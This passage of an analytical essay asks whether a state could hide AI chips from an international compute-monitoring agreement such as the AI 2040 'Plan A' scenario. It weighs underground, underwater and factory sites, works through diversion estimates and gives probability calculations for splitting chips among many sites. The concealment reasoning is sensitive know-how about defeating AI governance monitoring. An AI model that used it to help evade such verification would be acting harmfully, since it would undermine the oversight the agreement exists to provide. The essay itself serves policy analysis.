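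Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The lower figure rests on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may well do better because they have listening stations and informants as well as satellites.

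A site in this range with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. That is more computation than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some proposed agreements set much lower limits. One would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, and a group close to that size is far too small for satellites to find.

### Underground, underwater or inside a factory

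An owner who could not shrink the site might try to hide it from cameras underground, but the heat would still have to get out. The AI Futures Project's scenario for 2040 considers a secret Chinese data centre under a hydroelectric dam. This is a clever location because the dam supplies electricity that need never enter the public grid, and the river carries away the heat. Half a million H100s would give off around 500 megawatts, enough to warm 120 cubic metres of water a second by one degree Celsius. In a river with a hundred times that flow, the average rise would be about a hundredth of a degree. The water near the outlet would be warmer, and somebody might notice that the dam was sending less power to the cities than its flow allowed, though that shortfall would be easier to explain in a dry year.

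China has large underground military sites, and the online essay *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that one near the capital could contain an AI data centre. The essay acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal any that existed. That is true, but it is equally true of any other military building site. The empty tunnels in North Korea are a good reason to be careful with this kind of argument.

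An AI site can also get rid of its heat in sea water. China already has a publicly known underwater AI site about 30 yards down off the island of Hainan. According to The Washington Times (2025), it supports AI assistants that can handle roughly 7,000 conversations a second, and some of the companies involved are under American sanctions and have military ties.

A secret underwater site of any size would need power and data cables to the shore, and ships to install the equipment and recover it for repairs. Other countries watch shipping closely, and could inspect the seabed by submarine more easily than they could inspect the inside of a mountain. A state that already had a suitable mountain or dam would have little reason to build underwater.

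The best place to hide AI chips may be a factory that has used a lot of power for years. It already has a grid connection, guards and a fence, so satellite images would show little new construction. An aluminium smelter making 300,000 tonnes a year uses about as much electricity as 500,000 H100s. If chips replaced the smelting, trains would stop delivering raw material and the plant would stop producing metal, and an analyst who compared its power use with its output could notice the mismatch. Installing only 10,000 chips would avoid this problem, because they would use 2 percent of the smelter's power and the rest of the plant could keep running.

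### The AI 2040 estimate

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, estimates how much a state could hide. It recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development and make it visible to both sides. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect.

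The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the time the agreement began. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year ahead and that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. It counts chips as hidden unless the United States has unambiguous evidence of a violation, so the estimate could include a project that American officials strongly suspect.

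The middle estimate for undeclared chips is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has 500,000. The world would have about 200 million by the start of 2029, so these would be about 0.75 and 0.25 percent of the total.

In the blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, uses 1.5 percent as the most that China could hide. The other 98.5 percent would be in huge data centres or traceable through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, give about 99 percent as the share in large data centres that governments could declare.

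Chip smuggling is a reason to wonder whether these estimates are too low. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the top of the range for Plan A. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the smugglers had several years and faced patchy enforcement, and an inspection of ordinary Chinese data centres would find many of their chips. But the Plan A figure depends on governments enforcing a new agreement much better than the United States has enforced its export rules.

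The AI Futures Project worries less about a hidden AI project than the project's size might suggest, because it expects such a project to progress slowly. It is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Its follow-up post, *Plan A*, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make this process six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

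In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. A hidden project with 1.5 million would have 67 times less. If each tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, the slowdown is

6^(log₁₀ 67) ≈ 26

An explosion that would have taken one year with the open compute would take the hidden project about 26 years. With the lower value of 3.5 instead of 6, it would take about 10 years. This crudely extends the group's rule, but it fits Alexander's summary, in which the hidden project takes somewhat more than a decade. AI chips may also last only about five years in heavy use, so a project cut off from new supplies could lose most of its compute before it finished.

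The AI Futures Project's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they have asked for better analysis.

### Objections to the estimate

The calculation assumes that the hidden project must do its own research. If someone outside it discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, and the hidden project learned of it, a small number of chips might be enough. Plan A requires companies to publish their research ideas so that nobody can build up a secret lead, but this requirement also makes such a scenario more likely. A reader of AI 2040 proposed restricting publication. Another replied that the American and Chinese governments would still know the method, and that either could use it secretly.

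The plan addresses this by limiting research into better algorithms while letting the number of chips grow. A hidden project could pick up new ideas from outside but not the added chips, so it would fall further behind as the open stock grew. One of the plan's defenders estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which a hidden project would not have. If that is right, many published ideas would be of little use to it. How much algorithmic progress depends on compute is probably the most important question in the dispute, and nobody has good evidence on it. Anthropic's efficient training runs do not settle it, because the company also had plenty of compute for experiments.

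A hidden project could also skip much of the research by stealing a finished model, or by training its own model on a better model's answers. The scenario assumes the governments will be confident by January 2030 that they can prevent the theft of models. According to the follow-up post, they could wait longer if they were not confident.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects to the growing stock of legal chips, which he calls "dry tinder". The agreement would restrict how people used compute but let the world accumulate a vast amount of it. If the agreement collapsed, governments could turn all of that compute to AI research very quickly. A hidden project could make this worse, because a state with a better secret model might seize some of the declared data centres and run the model there. The project's small initial stock of chips would then matter little.

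Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that such a rule might be easier to enforce. But it would also make each hidden chip matter more. Half a million hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.25 percent of a world total of 200 million, but 10 percent of a total of 5 million. A government choosing between the two versions would have to weigh the risk of cheating against the risk of collapse.

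A state could also gain from cheating without achieving anything like an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is behind the United States and so would benefit from an enforced tie. For a state in that position, slowing its rival may be worth more than anything its own hidden project achieves. It could keep the project small and cautious, as insurance, and accept slow progress while the agreement held the leader back. An analyst who considers only whether the project could overtake the rest of the world would underestimate the state's reasons for starting it.

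Some readers doubt that either government would try to hide chips or sites. A state frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement might be too frightened to break it, especially if it expected the other side to bomb any undeclared site it found. The opposing argument is that each side would still be tempted to get slightly ahead, however dangerous it thought AI was. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the ban on biological weapons and expanded its programme anyway, so signing an agreement would be weak evidence that a state would comply.

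### Splitting the chips among many sites

A state with 500,000 H100-equivalents to hide could divide them among 50 sites of 10,000 each. Each site would draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which sites start to become hard to detect by satellite.

If each site has a chance p of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

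If a state splits its chips among 50 sites, each with an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is found is 92 percent. If each site has a 1 percent chance, that falls to about 40 percent. A single large site with an 80 percent chance of discovery would be safer than the first arrangement but riskier than the second. The state therefore gains from splitting its chips only if the smaller sites are far harder to find.

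Even smaller sites might be better. With 500 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, the chance of finding any given site would have to fall to 0.1 percent to keep the chance of finding at least one near 40 percent. That is conceivable, since a site of that size looks like a supermarket from above. But the state would need 500 buildings, an explanation for each, and people to maintain the machines in all of them.

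These percentages mean little without a period of time. If each site has a 1 percent chance of being found in a year, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is 60 percent over the first year but less than 1 percent over ten years. A project that needed a decade would have to keep the yearly risk per site at about 0.1 percent to have the same 60 percent chance of keeping every site hidden.

How much one discovery matters depends on whether the state is more afraid of losing chips or of being caught breaking an agreement. If each of the 50 sites had a 5 percent chance of being found, outsiders would find two or three on average, and the state would keep about 95 percent of its chips. Germany would gladly have accepted losses that small from bombing in 1944. But under an agreement, a single undeclared site could be enough to prove cheating, and the other side might respond by abandoning the agreement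 or attacking.

Dispersal also makes the chips less useful. Scattered chips depend on data links, much as Germany's aircraft factories depended on railways once production of the parts was scattered. During training, the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and chips sit idle when the links are too slow. Researchers are developing methods that need much less communication, which will make dispersal more practical. Dispersal would hinder a project less if it mostly ran finished models or tried many small experiments.

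The calculation's weakest assumption is that each site's risk of discovery is independent of the others. The sites would probably share a cooling equipment supplier, a design, a network and a headquarters, so one leak could expose many of them. In an extreme case, the only risk might be a single defector who knew every address. If that person had a 5 percent chance of defecting, each site would still have a 5 percent chance of discovery, but the chance that outsiders found at least one would be 5 percent instead of 92. The state would be much more likely to keep its secret, but if it failed, all 50 sites would be exposed at once.

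Real projects would fall somewhere between these extremes, and finding one site could make the others easier to find. Investigators would know its cover story, who had sold the chillers and how the building connected to the grid. Similarly, Western specialists knew what to ask at Biopreparat's institutes after Pasechnik had described the one he ran. To protect the remaining sites, the state would need different suppliers, designs and cover stories from the beginning, which would cost more and bring more people into the secret.
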